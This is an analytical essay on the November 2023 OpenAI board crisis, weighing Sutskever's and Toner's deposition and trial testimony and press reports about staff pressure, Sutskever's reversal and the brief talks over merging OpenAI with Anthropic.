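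The number of signatures probably overstates how many people were devoted to Altman. Staff knew that colleagues, and perhaps a returning Altman, would see who had not signed. Many also had a lot of money at stake. In a text that weekend about moving the staff to Microsoft, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, excluding Sutskever's. Altman and Brockman may also have been campaigning. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

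The directors also gave people little reason to take their side, and Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, did not help them. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati had been watching to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner lost her board seat that week and had cause for bitterness, but Murati's texts partly support her account. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. She had heard those reasons, though she may have found them inadequate, before her name appeared first on the letter accusing the board of failing to provide evidence.

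Toner made matters worse at a meeting between the directors and the executive team. Sutskever recalled that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to him, Toner replied with something to the effect that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He was paraphrasing two years later, but his account fits a text in which Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

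The remark is less outrageous than it sounds. A nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission, and OpenAI's was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in every area, benefits everyone. If the company endangered that mission, closing it could be the right decision. Toner was also under pressure to back down. According to her account in Fortune (2023), an OpenAI lawyer told her that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign at once, because the firing might bring the company down. Still, the remark was a very poor reply to executives who feared that their company was about to collapse. Sutskever accepted the principle behind it. He told Eddy he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the answer would be yes, but that at that point it was "definitely 'No'" for him.

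That difference over the mission largely explains why Sutskever changed sides and Toner did not. In a deposition excerpt quoted by Heath, a lawyer asked why he had withdrawn his support for the firing. "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed," he said. He gave the jury the same reason for signing the letter, and told them he felt he had "put my life into" the company. He may have come to this view late, since Reuters reported his testimony that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to hire the staff.

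Other explanations are less flattering. TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* says he "reportedly bowed to pressure from his colleagues", and he held $4 billion in shares that a collapse could have made worthless. He denied that he was worried about his equity on the Saturday, but he changed sides on the Monday, so his denial does not rule out money as a motive. By then, fear for the company, pressure from colleagues and self-interest all gave him reason to change sides, and he may not know how much each one mattered. His stated reason is at least reasonable, since Murati also testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

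That Monday, Sutskever wrote that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had "never intended to harm OpenAI". Many people took this to mean that he no longer believed his accusations, but his regret was about the removal and its effects, and he did not say that Altman had been honest. In May 2026 he was still telling the jury that an environment where executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal".

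## The talks about merging with Anthropic

Before Sutskever changed sides on the Monday, he took part in a call about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. The call became one of the most widely repeated parts of the deposition, although Eddy's questions about it fill less than two pages.

Anthropic was then about two years old and sold Claude, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Dario Amodei ran the company, which he had co-founded with his sister Daniela. According to The Information, both had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 over disagreements about how to run an AI company given how fast the technology was advancing and how risky it was. They did not leave on good terms. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a November 2023 press report that the scientist who went on to form Anthropic, evidently Dario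 Amodei, had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. If that is right, the directors who had just removed Altman were now talking to someone who had earlier asked the board to do so.

### Two calls in one weekend

Eddy asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director in November 2023. Sutskever said he had heard only speculation and had no direct confirmation. She then asked about a merger proposal, and he said he knew of one. He could not say whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, but he said "they reached out with a proposal to be merged with OpenAI", under which Anthropic would also "take over its leadership". He first dated the proposal to Saturday 18 November, then said it might have been Sunday.

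Taken literally, that answer means Anthropic proposed the merger, but moments earlier Sutskever had said he did not know who had approached whom. He was probably using "they" loosely. Either way, his testimony is poor evidence of who started the talks.

Sutskever was a much better witness to the calls themselves. On the first, Toner told the other directors about the proposal. The second was with Anthropic's leaders, and he remembered that both Amodeis and at least one other person took part. He recalled Anthropic "expressing their excitement" and also raising practical challenges. He believed those challenges were why the proposal went no further, but when Eddy asked what they were, he did not know. This is a little strange, since he had heard Anthropic raise them, though two years had passed. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

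Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. When Eddy asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." At trial in May 2026, he confirmed that the meeting had taken place and said, more mildly, that he was "not excited" about merging.

The Altman memo suggests a reason for opposing the merger that Sutskever did not give. It describes Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever told Eddy that he did not know the exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright. A merger under Anthropic's leadership would have given Amodei more than he had asked for then, and would probably have made him the boss of Sutskever, who was still chief scientist. The memo's examples of Altman setting people against each other included one headed "Daniela versus Mira", so Murati had some history with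 the Amodei family too.

### Toner's denial

In his most disputed answers, Sutskever said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of a merger than he was, and that he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

Soon after the transcript came out, Toner called "this part" of Sutskever's testimony false in a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote. She also disagreed with "his recollection that board members other than him were supportive of a merge".

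Toner denied only part of the episode. She accepted that the board and Anthropic had held a call, and she did not say that she had had no contact with Anthropic that weekend or that someone else had told the directors about the proposal. Sutskever had not said that she arranged the call, but both possibilities he offered Eddy involved her. Most readers would therefore take her for the go-between, and it was reasonable of her to object. If she did not set up the call, D'Angelo, McCauley, an adviser or someone at Anthropic presumably did. D'Angelo and Anthropic do not seem to have given any public account of it.

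Toner's word should count for more than Sutskever's on whether she arranged the call, because she would know and he said that he didn't. He was testifying under oath and she was posting on social media, but the oath adds little weight to his answer because it began with "I don't know".

The disagreement over support for the merger is smaller than it looks. Sutskever softened his account somewhat as Eddy pressed him. Asked whether all the other directors were supportive, he said that "at the very least, none were unsupportive", and he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for a merger. Toner's later account was somewhat closer to his. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported that in her video deposition, which jurors watched in May 2026, she said the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive. She had thought it "an option worth considering among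 our set of difficult options", but their short post does not make clear whether she meant the merger, the appointment or both.

The testimony does not contradict her post, because a director can think an option is worth considering without supporting it. It does show that she was more open to the idea than her post alone might suggest. Sutskever hated the idea, and he could easily have taken a colleague's willingness to discuss it as support. That seems the most likely explanation, and it does not require either of them to have lied.

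According to VocoLife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Toner said the call took place late at night, when the whole executive team was threatening to resign, and McCauley said Murati became reluctant to serve as interim chief executive once the employees revolted. This is an AI-generated summary of an AOL article, so its details may be garbled, but they fit Toner's remark about "difficult options". The directors' considering a merger under that pressure is only weak evidence that they had wanted one beforehand.

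### The reports of November 2023

The Information reported the talks before the deposition, on Monday 20 November 2023, citing a person with direct knowledge. The person said the board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic, and it was not clear whether the merger proposal had led to any serious discussion. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter, who gave much the same account and said he had declined both offers. In *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, Palazzolo, the reporter who broke the story, wrote that the idea "didn't get very far".

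In both of these accounts, the board approached Anthropic, whereas Sutskever's wording suggested that Anthropic approached the board. The board is more likely to have made the approach, because the directors were urgently looking for a chief executive and were calling other people too. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* says that after Amodei, and before settling on Shear, they tried Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. This is still uncertain, because the sources were anonymous and anyone speaking for Anthropic would have preferred a story in which it declined an offer.

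The second difference is in how Anthropic reacted, but "excitement" and a quick refusal can both be true. Amodei could hardly leave his own company to run a competitor, but a merger would have let him lead both. He could have liked that idea on the call and changed his mind within hours. Sutskever's statement that Anthropic raised obstacles and the talks then stopped may describe that refusal.

The deposition added detail and a named witness to a story almost two years old. Sutskever said who was on the call and what the mood was, and he revealed that the directors had differed over the idea. Sun (2025) called his testimony the "first direct confirmation" that the board had seriously explored a merger together with a new chief executive. It may have been the first on-record confirmation of the merger talks by someone who took part in them, but "seriously" is harder to defend because he said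 the discussions were brief.

### Claims of a near-merger

Sutskever described a merger proposal, a call among the directors and a call with Anthropic. He did not mention a price, a draft agreement or a vote, and neither did the reports of November 2023. Some later retellings say OpenAI came "within days" of merging with Anthropic, and Marketing AI Institute wrote that the deposition "shows just how close the company came", but nothing in Sutskever's testimony supports these claims.

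The timing also makes it less likely. The talks lasted little more than a day and a half, unless the directors still hoped to replace Shear with Amodei when they appointed Shear on the Sunday night.

Even two willing companies could not have completed such a deal in days, because US law normally requires the parties to a large merger to notify the antitrust authorities and wait 30 days before closing. The two companies' investors would have been another difficulty. Google and Amazon had stakes in Anthropic, as The Decoder noted at the time, and both compete with OpenAI's backer, Microsoft. Marketing AI Institute guessed that Sutskever meant investor agreements by "practical obstacles". That is a sensible guess, but Sutskever said under oath that he did not know what the obstacles were.

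At most, the two sides might have agreed in principle over the weekend. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the other three could have outvoted Sutskever. If they supported the merger as much as he remembered, his objection would not have stopped them, and the merger failed because Anthropic backed away. If Toner is right that they did not support it, the idea had little chance on either side. Either way, Sutskever did not save OpenAI from a merger, and he did not claim to have.

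The claim that the board considered Amodei as chief executive of the combined company is better founded. Sun attributed it to the deposition, but in the released excerpts Sutskever said only that Anthropic would "take over its leadership", without naming anyone for the job. The Information's coverage of the transcript was more careful, saying that a deal would "potentially" have put Amodei in charge. The evidence that the directors wanted him comes from 2023 reports and Toner's testimony. But according to those same reports he turned the job down, so it would be wrong to say that he was going to be chief executive.

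### The questions about Toner's ties

Eddy had asked Sutskever about connections between several people shortly before she turned to the memo and the merger. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants for AI safety among other causes. Holden Karnofsky was also associated with the foundation, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

Sutskever agreed to the family relationships but was vaguer about the rest. He had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, and he believed that Karnofsky had been associated with Anthropic "at least at some point". Eddy did not ask when. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, long after Altman's removal. He had also sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, so the same chain of acquaintances also leads to OpenAI. His marriage to Daniela Amodei did connect him to Anthropic in 2023, but it connects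 Toner to the company only indirectly, through Karnofsky and his wife.

Eddy then asked about the paper Toner had published in October 2023. It compared the two companies' approaches to safety and favoured Anthropic's, as Hetzner (2024) reported. Sutskever remembered that it praised Anthropic, but not what it had criticised OpenAI for. He found it "a strange thing for her to do", and when Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for a director, he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate".

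This is a fair complaint about a director's judgement, because Toner publicly ranked her own organisation below a competitor. It is fair even though her job was to research AI policy and a board that existed to put the mission ahead of profit could accept more public criticism than most. But Altman's attempt to use the paper to push her off the board gave the directors much more reason to act against him than anything she had written about Anthropic.

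Eddy never said outright what he wanted these questions to prove. Together they suggest that Toner admired Anthropic, knew people close to it, helped remove its rival's chief executive and then favoured giving Anthropic control of OpenAI. That sequence looks more sinister than the evidence supports. In every account, including Sutskever's, the merger proposal came after the firing. The excerpts contain no message, meeting or promise from Anthropic before 17 November, and Sutskever could only speculate when Eddy asked him about outreach from the company.

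A good deal of evidence also suggests that Anthropic was not behind the removal. In the deposition that Heath excerpted, McCauley accepted six incidents as factors in the firing, none of which involved Anthropic. Murati, the memo's main source, wanted Altman to stay. Sutskever, who cast the deciding vote, disliked Toner's paper, thought Amodei's old demands were unfair and opposed the merger as soon as he heard of it. If Anthropic was behind the removal, it is unclear why it would have relied on him.
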